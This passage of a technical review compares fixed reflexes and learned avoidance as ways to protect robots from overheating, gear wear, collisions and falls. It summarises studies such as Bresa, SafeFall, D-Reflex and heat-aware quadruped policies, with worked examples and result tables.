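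π⁺(a|s) ∝ π_avoid(a|s) × exp(ηQ⁺(s, a))

In this formula, η sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose the harm-avoiding policy gives a shortcut past the table a probability of 10% and a detour 90%, and the expected rewards are 0.8 for the shortcut and 0.7 for the detour. The goal-seeking policy then takes the shortcut 23% of the time when η is 10 and 94% of the time when η is 50.

Early in training, both policies are poor, and an overconfident one can bias the other toward bad actions. Wang and Uchibe reduce this risk by mixing each policy's probabilities with a uniform distribution over all actions before the other policy uses them.

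They tested the method in simulation on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that used a camera and a laser scanner to find a goal in three mazes. The robot earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for a collision. A standard agent with a single value function took the longest routes and had the most collisions. The new method had a steadier collision rate than softDMP and routes of competitive length, although it learned a little more slowly at first.

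The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Wang and Uchibe tuned it for this study but ran the older methods with settings from earlier work. Another agent with a single value function, which averaged over possible actions instead of assuming the best one, also had far fewer collisions than the standard agent. A robot can therefore gain some of this safety without a separate punishment system.

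### Learning about damage by causing it

Wang and Uchibe contrast their approach, which learns from failures, with methods that concentrate on preventing them. Critics of learned avoidance object that a real robot may not survive the failures it needs to learn from. According to earlier work that Koryakovskiy cites, the gearboxes of the robot Leo withstand only about five minutes of learning if Leo starts without a preprogrammed controller. The learning program makes large, rapid changes in motor torque, which wear out the aluminium gears.

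Koryakovskiy compared nine ways of choosing actions during learning, using the fatigue formula to estimate gear wear. He did this in simulation, because repeating it on Leo would have kept damaging the robot. Each method had 50 separate runs. These four give an idea of the range:

| How the robot chooses its motor voltages | Gears worn out | Time to first gear failure | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the best estimate | 69 | 4.4 minutes | 1,984 |
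| Picks at random 5% of the time | 79 | 4.4 minutes | 3,529 |
| Adds smoothly varying noise 5% of the time | 63 | 4.4 minutes | 2,098 |
| Changes by at most one voltage level at a time | 1.9 | 339 minutes | 5,099 |

Even the robot that never acted at random wore out 69 gears, so random actions did not cause most of the wear. Limiting each change in voltage almost eliminated the wear, but the robot fell far more often, and no method minimized damage from both gear wear and falls. Koryakovskiy suggests that catching a fall may require the same sudden reversals that wear the gears.

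The usual reply is to train in a simulator, where no real gear can break. In 2018, Koryakovskiy thought this was only a partial answer, because simulators represented impacts, friction and the play between gear teeth poorly, so policies trained in them usually needed more learning on the real robot. Olaf is a more recent counterexample, because its policy protected the real neck motor without further learning on the robot.

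Heat is comparatively easy to simulate, but impacts and gear wear depend on details that Koryakovskiy describes as difficult to model. Training on many simulated robots with slightly different properties can help, and he cites studies in which the resulting policies also worked with properties outside the training range. But even a good simulator can't show whether a particular gearbox was weaker than the rest when it left the factory.

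### When each body wears differently

*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) deals with this last difficulty. It argues that a robot can discover how fast its body wears only by wearing it out. The agents in its main comparison therefore keep their weights fixed throughout their working lives. The paper is a single-author preprint from September, and all its results come from simulation.

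Each agent receives a nociceptive signal, which rises with the load of the current work and with the wear the body has already suffered. It then chooses how to divide its time among several jobs:

maximise Σ aⱼyⱼ subject to Σ aⱼcⱼ ≤ τ

For each job j, aⱼ is the share of time the agent spends on it, yⱼ is the yield and cⱼ is the signal the agent remembers from doing it. The ceiling τ limits the total. The signal constrains the agent's choice of work, and no penalty trains the agent to avoid the signal. These results therefore support using a damage signal more directly than they support learning from penalties.

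Maass simulated 2,000 floor layers whose knee cartilage wears at different rates, 500 care robots that lift patients until they lose their certification, and 500 rovers. Some agents had no signal and worked at full effort, some spared themselves from the first day, and others had the signal with or without memory:

| | No signal | Cautious from the start | Signal only | Signal and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
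| Floor layer: age when work ends | 55.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Care robot: months in service | 51.5 | 167.5 | 323.3 | 289.2 |
| Rover: months in service | 120 | 301 | 316 | 318 |

The floor layer's gain comes mostly from memory. The signal from heavy work fades once that work stops, so an agent that remembers only the last period soon returns to heavy work, on average 6.6 times in a career, while an agent with a lasting memory never does. Of the 2,000 bodies, 69% worked longer and none stopped earlier, although 23% produced less over their careers.

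The care robot did best without memory because it could read the load on each motor and calculate the wear from any job, including jobs it had never tried. Remembering past signals only made it more cautious, and it lost 34 months as a result. The rover gained little from the signal because its wear follows predictably from its load, so working gently from the first day helped almost as much.

The cautious floor layer also worked longer than the one with signal and memory, although it produced less (34.4 units against 36.1). Maass excludes it as a baseline because it already knows which work is gentlest. Someone new to the trade would not know this, but a robot's manufacturer often would, so the cautious agent may be the fairer comparison for robots. The care robot's signal still almost doubles its service life compared with the cautious agent's.

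Maass also trained policies by reinforcement learning, subtracting the signal from the reward. One experiment used a fleet of machines, each with a hidden defect that made one of eight kinds of work dangerous for it. A machine was lost after its third incident. Policies with the signal and memory lost 15% of their machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without memory. The loss was this low only when training left out the usual incentive for the policy to vary its actions. With that incentive, it was 38%.

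Removing the penalty from the reward made no significant difference, because a machine that has been written off stops earning task reward anyway. Maass then changed the simulation so that incidents never led to a write-off. After a first incident, policies trained without the penalty did about 15% more of the harmful work than of the other kinds. With the penalty, the difference was 3%. In this fleet, the penalty mattered when damage did not already reduce the task reward. It may also matter for slow gear wear if the gears outlast the period that training covers.

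A fixed rule can also remove the need for the signal. When Maass limited how much of the day any floor layer could kneel, the signal and memory shortened the average career by about a year and caused 44% of the bodies to stop work earlier.

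## The case for combining the two

Engineers who use both kinds of protection argue that each makes up for a weakness in the other. On the lifting arm, the 80 °C cutoff works from the first day, before the policy has learned anything. The policy then learns from a heat penalty to keep the motor cool enough that the cutoff seldom interrupts a lift.

In that arm, the cutoff and the policy work independently. Researchers have also tried to connect the two kinds of protection. They have run a learned danger estimate at reflex speed, kept a safety filter on during training, and given a simulated agent built-in caution that fades with experience.

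### A danger estimate at the speed of a reflex

A policy chooses an action at intervals, and conditions can change before the next choice. Suppose the lifting arm's policy picks a 3 cm move that looks safe. Halfway through, a crate slips and the move becomes dangerous. A force threshold could stop the arm, but it can't easily distinguish a harmful push from the contact the job requires.

Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025), in *Bresa*, put a learned danger estimate into the fast loop that carries out each move. Their algorithm works as follows:

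1. The task policy picks a large move, such as 3 cm to the left.
2. A controller divides the move into small steps.
3. Before each step, a neural network called the safety critic estimates the risk of taking it.
4. If the risk is below a threshold, the robot takes the step. If it is above, the controller abandons the rest of the move, and a recovery policy trained to escape danger chooses the next one.

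In one simulation, a 3-unit move consists of 0.2-unit steps, so the critic checks the risk up to 15 times for each decision by the task policy.

The threshold and the rule for interrupting a move are fixed, as in an ordinary reflex, while training shapes the risk estimate and the escape movement. The safety critic first learns from a large set of random moves, including thousands that broke a safety limit, then keeps learning alongside the two policies.

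When a move is interrupted, the robot carries out only part of what the policy chose. Zhang and colleagues therefore train on the completed part, which worked better in early tests than training on the intended move. They also discount the future more steeply for the critic than for the task policy, because danger is usually more immediate than the goal. With their settings for the first task below, a violation five steps away counts for 12% of its full value in the critic, while a reward at the same distance counts for 77% in the task policy.

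The baseline for comparison had the same components but checked the risk only once per decision. In the navigation task, a simulated agent crossed a plane with six obstacles while random disturbances pushed it off course. In the maze task, a simulated arm without a camera felt its way along a channel 50 mm wide with a peg 30 mm across. The channel had four turns and three loose balls. The peg could touch the walls, but a force above 30 newtons counted as a violation. In both tasks a violation ended the attempt. These are averages over 12 training runs:

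| Task | Method | Attempts | Successes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Baseline | 120 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Navigation | Bresa | 120 | 61.8 | 1.1 |
| Maze | Baseline | 500 | 10.5 | 271.1 |
| Maze | Bresa | 500 | 81.6 | 165.6 |

Bresa improved the success rate more than it reduced the violations. In the maze, a third of its attempts still ended with too much force, compared with 54% for the baseline, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator. Results varied widely between training runs, and the best three runs averaged 236 successes. The best trained model completed 196 of 200 simulated test runs, with two violations.

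Zhang and colleagues trained that model for longer and transferred it to a real seven-joint Franka arm without further learning. The arm completed ten runs in a row without a violation, although the team added obstacles and pushed it with a stick. This is encouraging, but an arm that failed one run in four would still have a 6% chance of completing ten in a row. The team did not run the baseline on the real arm, so the result doesn't show that the fast check prevented violations. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that Bresa depends heavily on settings such as the size of each move, and that they have tried it on only one task with physical contact.

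### Training behind a safety filter

Bresa's safety critic can miss dangers because it is still learning while the task policy explores. Engineers can instead build a safety filter first and leave it on throughout training. A common worry is that the filter will slow the policy's learning or keep it from finding the best solution.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an ideal filter does not lower the performance that training can eventually reach. The proof starts from the largest set of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. In each of these states s, A_safe(s) is the set of actions that are certain to keep the robot inside the set. A perfect filter φ satisfies two conditions:

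φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every action a

φ(s, a) = a if a is already in A_safe(s)

The second condition makes the filter "least restrictive", because it never changes an action that was already safe.

According to the theorem, a robot that trains behind such a filter never leaves the safe set, however bad its policy is. A training method that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter on. Finally, if the trained policy comes within ε of the best score possible behind the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best policy that never breaks the safety limits:

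V_policy+filter(s) ≥ V_best safe(s) − ε

Here V is the expected return from state s. The best score with the filter equals the best safe score. The filter passes every safe action unchanged, so the robot can still follow the best safe policy. The robot also never carries out an unsafe action, so it cannot score higher than that policy.

Suppose the lifting arm earns 0.6 points for a slow swing, 0.8 for a medium one and 1 for a fast one, but a fast swing hits the table. A perfect filter turns every fast swing into a medium one, and the trained arm earns 0.8 points, the most any safe arm could earn. An overcautious filter that also blocked medium swings would limit the arm to 0.6 points, however long it trained.

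The theorem has four assumptions:

- The states and actions meet some technical conditions, and the safe set is not empty.
- Every training run starts in the safe set.
- The robot's physics and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- A perfect filter exists and does not change.

The robot must also keep the same filter when it goes to work.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. The standard way to calculate such a filter does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and a six-joint arm has twelve, an angle and a speed for each joint. Engineers therefore have to approximate the filter, and the theorem doesn't quantify how much worse an approximate filter performs.

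The same paper tests two approximations on a simulated car. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. Cars with this filter had no violations during training, in two tasks with five runs each. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two methods that trained without a filter.

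With both filters, the cars eventually scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones. When the task was to circle quickly inside a walled square, the simulating filter even sped up learning, probably because the car spent no time on crashes. The lifting arm could use a similar filter, since its brake lets it stop safely.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extended this approach to robots that compete. In their simulated game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2-by-3-metre field, and the first to reach the other's line wins. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. The team first trained a filter against a simulated opponent rewarded only for making the robot fail, then trained the playing policies with the filter on.

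The reward did not penalize filter interventions, and the policy had no direct information about the filter, but an intervention at a bad moment can make the robot lose the game. Wu and colleagues argue that the policy therefore learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing moves the filter rarely has to change.

In simulation, their robot won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90%. The best robot trained and tested without a filter won 56% and avoided violations in 84%. A real robot then played an attack-and-defence version against a person, with ten trials in each role. As attacker, it reached the line seven times and had two violations. As defender, it kept the person out seven times and had one violation. The closest competitor succeeded five times as attacker and six as defender, a small difference for so few trials.

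Wu and colleagues do not report how many times the filter intervened, so their evidence for cooperation is indirect. It comes mainly from robots that received the same filter only after training and played much worse. The filter also lets some violations through, and a violation in one game out of ten would be far too many for a protective stop on an industrial arm.

### An inborn caution that fades

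A filter that suits an inexperienced robot may be too cautious for one that knows its surroundings. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* describes the Pavlovian avoidance model, in which protection weakens as the agent learns. In psychology, a situation triggers a Pavlovian response whether or not the response helps. A person may let go of a hot pan even when doing so would spill boiling water.

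The model contains two learning systems. The instrumental system learns Q(s, a), the usual estimate of future reward minus future punishment. The Pavlovian system learns only V_p(s), the punishment to expect in state s, and uses it to make withdrawal more attractive:

- score of a withdrawal = (1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωV_p(s)
- score of any other action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a)

The agent usually takes the action with the highest score. The mixing weight ω ranges from 0 (instrumental system only) to 1 (Pavlovian system only).

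Suppose the lifting arm is near the table's edge, where going forward has a value of 0.6, pulling back has a value of 0.2, and the expected punishment is 0.5. The scores depend on ω:

| Weight ω | Go forward | Pull back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

At 0.1 the arm goes forward. At 0.5 it slightly favors pulling back, and at 0.9 the value of delivering the crate hardly matters.

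In the flexible version, ω depends on how wrong the agent's recent predictions have been. If δ is the difference between what the agent expected and what happened, the model keeps a running average of its size, Ω, and scales it by a constant κ:

Ω ← 0.94Ω + 0.06|δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

The numbers 0.94 and 0.06 follow from the settings for the main simulation, where κ was 6.5. An average error of 0.1 therefore gives a weight of 0.65. As the predictions improve, Ω falls and the instrumental system takes over.

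The simulated agent had to cross a grid to a goal worth 1 point while avoiding squares that each deducted 0.1 points. One move in ten slipped sideways. The team counted the pain and steps each agent accumulated over 1,000 attempts.

Agents with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 suffered less pain but needed more steps than an agent with no Pavlovian system, and both effects were stronger at 0.5. The agent with a weight of 0.9 did badly on both pain and steps, because its fear kept it from finding the goal and the attempt continued until it reached the goal. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 and fell no further because the random slips made some errors unavoidable.

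These results have a few limits. The team tuned the flexible weight separately for each grid and claims only that some settings work well. The agent also learned its withdrawal moves beforehand, in the same grid with punishments but no goal. The team treats this as a stand-in for evolution, but a robot would need a simulator for this earlier learning. Finally, ω and V_p both started at zero, so the agent knew how to withdraw but not what to withdraw from. It could not anticipate its first painful square, whereas a fixed reflex would have worked on the first contact.

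A constant bias can also stop an agent from finding a better option. In another simulation, the left path led to a reward of 0.1 points, while the right path led to a reward of 1 point but also to at least 0.5 points of pain. Taking delays into account, the right path was slightly better. An agent without the Pavlovian system visited both sides about equally, but as the bias grew stronger, the agent chose the smaller reward more often. This may be acceptable for a robot if the pain represents permanent damage.

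The team also looked for a flexible weight in people. Twenty-eight volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets saw jellyfish in four colours. In each of 240 trials, they either touched the jellyfish or pulled their hand back. For two of the colours, the right choice avoided a painful electric shock 80% of the time throughout, and the wrong choice usually brought one. For the other two, shocks came 50% of the time in the first half of the trials, whatever the person did. In the second half, these colours followed the 80% rule too.

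The volunteers averaged 89 shocks, compared with about 66 for perfect choices and 120 for guessing. If the model is right, people should lean more towards withdrawal while the outcomes are unpredictable, but direct measures of the volunteers' choices and reaction times showed no significant effect of this kind. The team then fitted several models to the data, and the one with a flexible weight fitted best, both for the choices alone and for choices and reaction times together.

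This is modest support. The fit improved most when a general preference for touching or withdrawing was added, which had nothing to do with learned fear and for most people was a preference for touching. Unpredictability also only decreased during the experiment, so a fear that wore off with time might have produced much the same pattern. The team agrees that a stricter test would include colours that become less predictable.

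### The wider argument from animals

Mahajan and Seymour, who also worked on the Pavlovian model, make the general case for combining protections in their October 2026 review. They describe safety as "a dynamic interplay between reactive instincts and deliberative planning". Inborn tendencies protect an animal before it has learned anything, and learned values take over where experience is reliable. A separate memory for punishment keeps later rewards from erasing what the animal learned about danger.

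Mahajan and Seymour's review divides engineering methods into those that change the goal of learning and those that change how the robot explores. A damage budget changes the goal, while a withdrawal bias changes only which actions the robot tries. They think methods of the first kind are more fully developed in artificial intelligence, while animals offer more examples of safe exploration. Many animals, for instance, are wary of anything new, much like a robot whose value estimates start out low for unfamiliar states.

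Animals approach a new object, retreat and approach again, which a single fixed level of wariness does not explain. Mahajan and Seymour describe a proposal in which the animal's current belief about the threat raises or lowers its inborn caution. They also suggest that a robot could follow whichever of the two systems has recently predicted outcomes better.

They accept that caution reduces efficiency, which they call the safety-efficiency trade-off, and cite theoretical work in which stricter limits slow the learning of rewards. This doesn't contradict the safety-filter theorem, which concerns the final result, not how long it takes to reach it. But the trade-off is not universal, since the circling car learned faster with its filter.

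Some researchers think certain harms may be better treated as absolute limits than as costs to weigh against reward. On a lifting arm, a fixed cutoff could prevent motor burnout, while a learned penalty could discourage slow gear wear. Animals are less strict, because hunger or thirst can suppress the lasting pain of an injury while they look for food or water.

Much of the review's evidence comes from brains and behaviour, and it gives few robot examples. In one, a TurtleBot running a version of MaxPain learned to avoid pain early on, which helped it reach its goal later. Mahajan and Seymour also point out that very few frameworks cover both external dangers and faults in the robot's own body. The lifting arm needs protection from the table and from its own heat, and for now its designers would probably have to build the two protections separately.

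### When the layers work against each other

Critics of combined designs object that a reflex and a policy can interfere with each other. If the lifting arm's policy keeps commanding a swing towards the table and the filter keeps pulling the arm back, the arm may shake in place without delivering anything. Engineers call this chattering. In a humanoid robot, the policy can also cancel the reflex.

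The best evidence for this objection comes from Wu and colleagues' own experiments. They took robots trained by four other methods and added the finished filter afterwards. In the simulated attack-and-defence game, this often made the robots worse:

| How the robot was trained | Games won without filter | Games won with filter | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
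| Each violation ends the attempt | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Each violation carries a penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| A limit on violations in each policy update | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| A limit on violations with an adjustable penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter to the first method lowered its share of wins by 22 percentage points and did not make it safer, although that method's training runs varied considerably. The robot trained with the filter from the start won 77.5% of its games and was safe in 87.9%. In the game where both robots had the same task, adding the filter late made every method safer and changed the share of wins by at most 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the older policies, which kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play.

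Training behind the filter is the obvious remedy, but an abrupt filter can make training harder. In the example with three speeds, the filter turns both medium and fast swings into medium ones. The arm gets 0.8 points either way, so its policy doesn't learn that a fast swing is dangerous and may come to depend on the filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* argues similarly that when a filter replaces an action completely, the result no longer depends on what the policy proposed, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next intervention.

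The paper's alternative, AutoSafe, blends the policy's action with a safe one:

a_executed = (1 − λ)a_policy + λa_safe

The weight λ on the safe action rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. Suppose the policy commands a swing at 0.8 metres per second and the safe action is to stand still. At λ = 0.25, the arm swings at 0.6 metres per second. A faster command would still produce a faster swing, so the policy can learn from the difference. The blend also reduces the variance of the random variation that the policy uses to explore, to 56% at λ = 0.25, which makes an accidental collision near the table less likely.

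In simulated tests, AutoSafe was about as safe as standard filters and learned more smoothly. The team also trained it on a real cart that balances a pole. Engineers design the safe action in advance, so part of the protection stays fixed.

But blending can also create danger. If the policy steers left around a post and the safe action steers right, an equal mixture of the two drives the robot straight into the post. AutoSafe can keep hard triggers for checks on individual actions, but the robot then switches abruptly again each time one fires.

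## Which protection carries over to new situations

If the lifting arm moves to another warehouse, four things may change. Engineers may give it a new job or a newly trained policy. They may also fit a heavier gripper. The building may be 15 degrees hotter, and the arm may meet a hazard that nobody planned for, such as water dripping into a joint. People who claim that a protection "generalises" can be referring to any one of these changes, and a protection that works well after one may work badly after another.

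### A new task or a new policy

As the limp reaction showed, a fixed reflex should work with any policy, because it doesn't depend on the policy's commands. A new task can cause more trouble than a new policy. If the arm's next job is to wipe tables, ordinary contact may set off its collision reflex all day, so the arm would stay undamaged but get little done.

Learned avoidance usually sits in the same neural network as the robot's task skills, so engineers who replace that network have to train the avoidance again. A protection with its own network is easier to keep. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy that takes over a humanoid robot when a fall becomes unavoidable, then paired it in simulation with a walking controller whose gait was very different from the one used in training. The peak contact force was 2,644 newtons, half the 5,287 newtons under a fixed response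 in which the joints simply resist movement.

However, the team had to retrain the network that detects falls, because the new gait changed the robot's normal motion. A fixed trigger could have the same problem. A tilt limit that suits a slow walk might trigger the reflex constantly when the robot runs.

### A hazard that nobody listed

A fixed reflex responds to a measurement, whatever caused it. A temperature cutoff trips whether the heat comes from a heavy crate, a blocked air vent or a dragging brake, even if its designers didn't think of all three. But they did have to foresee overheating and install a temperature sensor. Water in a joint could corrode the gears for weeks without raising the temperature, and the cutoff wouldn't trip.

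Learned avoidance also depends on its designers' foresight. Training can subtract points for water damage only if the simulator includes water and someone has written a penalty for it. But training can also instill a habit that happens to help with other hazards. For example, an arm that learns to use less torque because of a heat penalty should also wear its gears more slowly.

Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, found that penalising predicted motor temperatures had a side benefit for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Although they dropped an existing penalty on joint power, the robot used 42% less electricity with a 5 kg load than one trained with the power penalty.

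A side benefit like this occurs only if the same behaviour also reduces the unlisted hazard. Using less torque won't keep water out of a joint. It could even do harm. For instance, an arm that carries crates close to its base to save torque could be exposed to a hot pipe running past the base.

Meng and colleagues came closest to testing an unlisted hazard. Their training simulated six causes of falls, including pushes, slips, delays and obstacles up to 15 cm high. On the real robot, they also tried a misstep off a 30 cm platform and a trip while running at 3 metres per second. The robot made protective movements in these falls, but the team gives no separate damage figures for these tests. They say that the method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, and that falls on stairs and ledges are too different from the ones in training.

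### A changed body

A reflex's threshold is set for a particular part. If a technician fits a replacement shoulder motor whose insulation fails at 70 °C, a cutoff at 80 °C won't protect it. A heavier gripper causes false stops, just as an unexpectedly heavy crate does. An engineer can correct either problem by looking up a number and changing a setting, but might forget to do so.

Designers usually prepare learned avoidance for new situations by varying the simulated body during training. Ségas and colleagues trained with loads from 0 to 5 kg and moved the centre of mass of the robot's torso forwards and backwards by up to 5 cm. A 10 kg load would still be outside this range. Differences that nobody can measure in advance, such as the hidden wear rates in Maass's simulations, are harder to include.

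The heat model used in training may carry over to more situations than the policy itself. Ségas and colleagues fitted the model to one Go2 and tested it on further runs, including runs with a second Go2 and with loads of up to 10 kg. Its typical error stayed below 1 °C. The team tested the finished policy's endurance only with loads of up to 5 kg, but engineers could probably use the same model to train a policy for heavier loads.

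### When stopping makes the robot fall

The most serious change of body is from an arm to a robot that has to balance. The lifting arm can lose power safely because a brake locks its shoulder. A humanoid's leg motors must keep working to hold it up, so cutting power to protect one knee motor can make the robot fall.

In *First do not fall*, Anne, Dalin and colleagues (2022) cut the power to one knee of TALOS, a humanoid robot that stands 1.75 metres tall and weighs 100 kg. The robot fell unless another protection acted.

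Locking the joints is safe only if the robot happens to be balanced at that moment. In mid-step, a locked robot tips over like a pole. If its mass were concentrated at one point, a small lean θ would grow as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where θ₀ is the lean at the start, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. With h at 0.9 metres, a lean of 2 degrees past the balance point becomes 20 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. A robot that is already moving forwards falls sooner.

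Designers could write a better fixed reflex, for example one that makes the robot kneel at 75 °C, before the cutoff removes power. This should work for heat, which usually builds up over minutes. A fixed reflex helps much less when a motor fails in mid-step, because the movement that prevents a fall depends on the robot's posture and on what is within reach.

Anne and colleagues built a protection for that case, called D-Reflex, which has a fixed trigger and a learned response. It starts when the control board of a leg joint stops responding or reports an error. A trained neural network then uses the robot's posture and the distance and angle of a nearby wall to estimate, for each of 441 points on the wall, the chance that placing a hand there would prevent a fall. A conventional controller moves the hand to the best point. Choosing the point takes about 17 milliseconds on the robot's own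 computer.

The network learned from examples and not from a reward penalty. The team simulated 2,000 combinations of posture, wall and leg damage, tried every hand position in each, and trained the network to predict which positions worked. The damage included missing parts, limp joints and locked joints, and the network was not told which had occurred. In only 37.6% of the cases did enough hand positions work for the team to call the fall avoidable. These are the results for those cases:

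| Response to the fault | Falls avoided |
|---|---|
| None | 26.4% |
| Hand to a random point | 19.8% |
| Hand always to the same point, the best on average | 47.3% |
| Hand to the point chosen by D-Reflex | 76.4% |

Always reaching for the same point is a fixed reflex, and it had the same trigger as D-Reflex, the learned response, so the two can be compared directly. D-Reflex did much better because the right place for the hand varies with the posture and the wall. It also coped with some change in the environment. The team trained it on a wall with a friction coefficient of 1, and its success rate fell from 85% to 67.5% when they lowered the coefficient to 0.4. On the real robot, it prevented the fall in three of four situations.

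Unlike D-Reflex, which needs a wall, SafeFall assumes that the fall will happen and tries to limit the damage. Its trigger is a small neural network that runs 50 times a second on the tilt and rotation of the pelvis and the movement of every joint. The team trained it on 65,536 simulated sequences of a Unitree G1 humanoid losing its balance. They labelled the first two-thirds of each sequence as safe and the last moments before impact as falling, and left out the ambiguous part in between.

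Once the trigger fires, a second policy controls the joints until the robot has landed. This policy did learn from penalties for large forces on the body and joints, and the same contact force counted 2,000 times as much on the head or hands as on the torso. The trained robot pulls in its legs to land on its lower body first, braces itself with its elbows, and turns its hands away from the ground. It sometimes rotates its waist by 180 degrees, farther than a person can.

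Meng and colleagues compared it with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response to the fall | Peak joint torque (N·m) | Peak contact force (N) | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 613 | 4,036 | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 402 | 3,132 | 82% |
| Let the joints move against resistance | 304 | 3,138 | 56% |
| SafeFall | 132 | 1,279 | 0.7% |

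SafeFall's headline results are a 78.4% reduction in torque and a 68.3% reduction in contact force, compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Damping, which lets the joints move against resistance, is a better fixed response and a fairer comparison. Compared with damping, SafeFall reduces torque by 57% and contact force by 59%.

On the real G1, SafeFall reduced peak impulse (force added up over time) by 22.1% compared with damping, from 367.1 to 286.1 newton-seconds. A similar measure fell by 18% in simulation, so the 22.1% figure doesn't mean that the method failed to transfer. The size of the benefit depends a good deal on what one measures. The team did not test a complete power cut, in which the motors would offer no controlled resistance.

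The trigger has to balance warning time against false alarms. It gave 0.29 to 0.70 seconds of warning and misjudged 0.04% to 0.16% of stable states, depending on how much of each fall the team labelled as falling. At 50 readings a second, an error rate of 0.06% would produce 108 false readings an hour, and a single one could make a walking robot throw itself to the ground. Ordinary walking should cause fewer errors, because the test walks were full of disturbances. The real robot had no false alarms when the team pushed it, but this evidence alone would not be enough to approve an emergency stop.

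*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) argues that older hand-designed fall strategies work in the scenarios they target but rely on simplified physics or preset contacts. The results for TALOS and the G1 fit that description. These results also show that training can improve the response without replacing the trigger, since D-Reflex starts from an ordinary fault signal.

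### Heat in a changed environment

Motor heat favours the fixed reflex more, because a temperature cutoff needs no adjustment for a heatwave. At 8 amperes, the motor in the earlier calculation levels off at 89 °C in a 25 °C room. In a 40 °C room it would reach 104 °C without a cutoff. A cutoff at 100 °C would stop the motor in time, but would also stop the robot's work.

Walking robots can overheat in ordinary use. According to Ségas and colleagues, a Go2 running its factory software and carrying no load shuts down after about two hours of walking at 1 metre per second in a 27 °C room, with charge left in the battery. Several teams have therefore trained walking policies to produce less heat.

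In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave a policy the temperatures of all twelve motors in a Unitree A1 and a penalty much like Olaf's. Each training run lasted 20 seconds, too short for a motor to heat up much, so they started many runs with motors already near the 60 °C limit.

Ségas and colleagues solved the same problem without giving the policy any temperatures. They penalise the temperature at which each motor would eventually settle if the robot kept its present gait. Ten extra watts of heat raise a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but they raise its predicted final temperature by about 20 degrees, so the penalty changes almost at once. The predictions for all the motors come from one set of linear equations:

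A T_final = b

A describes how heat flows between the motors, the body and the air, and b contains the heat from the gait and the room temperature. The penalty falls mainly on the hottest motors, because one hot motor is enough to shut the robot down. The trained robot walks on straighter legs, which takes less torque at the knees.

In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, the team froze an ordinary walking policy and trained a second one to correct it as the motors warmed up. All three approaches greatly extended how long the robot could walk:

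| Test | Ordinary policy | Heat-aware policy |
|---|---|---|
| A1, 3 kg, flat ground (Qian and colleagues) | Overheated after 7 minutes | Emptied the battery after 26 minutes |
| A1, 3 kg, outdoor route with stairs (*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety*) | Overheated after 5 minutes | Finished the 650-metre route in 13 minutes |
| Go2, 5 kg, flat ground (Ségas and colleagues) | Overheated after 19 minutes | Emptied the battery after 174 minutes |
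| Go2, no load, factory circuit with stairs (Ségas and colleagues) | Overheated after 111 minutes | Emptied the battery after 193 minutes |

These policies kept the robot from overheating, whereas a shutdown can only stop a walk after the robot has become too hot. But every load in the table lies within the range that the team used in training. The results therefore show that learned avoidance works on real robots in familiar conditions, but are weaker evidence that it works in unfamiliar ones.

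One of the outdoor tests included unfamiliar conditions. For comparison, the A1 team trained a single network first to walk on difficult terrain and then to limit heat on nearly flat ground. Outdoors, the robot kept its motors cool but lost its balance going down some stairs and fell. It had practised on stairs before the heat training, which apparently spoiled that skill. When the team tried the heat training on difficult terrain instead, the robot ended up standing still.

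The corrective policy handled the stairs, which had been part of its training. In simulation, the team also started the robot on stairs and slopes with its motors at 58 °C, just below the limit. The robot overheated in about 70% of these trials with the ordinary policy and in fewer than 10% with the corrective one. But with the corrective policy, it drifted off its path in about 70% of the trials on stairs, apparently because turning aside reduced the heating. For a delivery robot, leaving the path might be as much of a failure as shutting down.

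The Go2's policy receives no temperature readings, so the robot walks the same way however hot the room is. In a 26 °C room, its hottest motor ended the loaded walk 14 degrees below the shutdown threshold. Each extra degree in the room raises the motor's final temperature by at least a degree, so the motor would probably reach the threshold in a room at about 40 °C. The fixed cutoff would then have to protect it. The A1 policies could respond to the extra heat because they receive temperature readings, but their training only covered air temperatures up to 35 °C.

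### Safety training and noisy sensors

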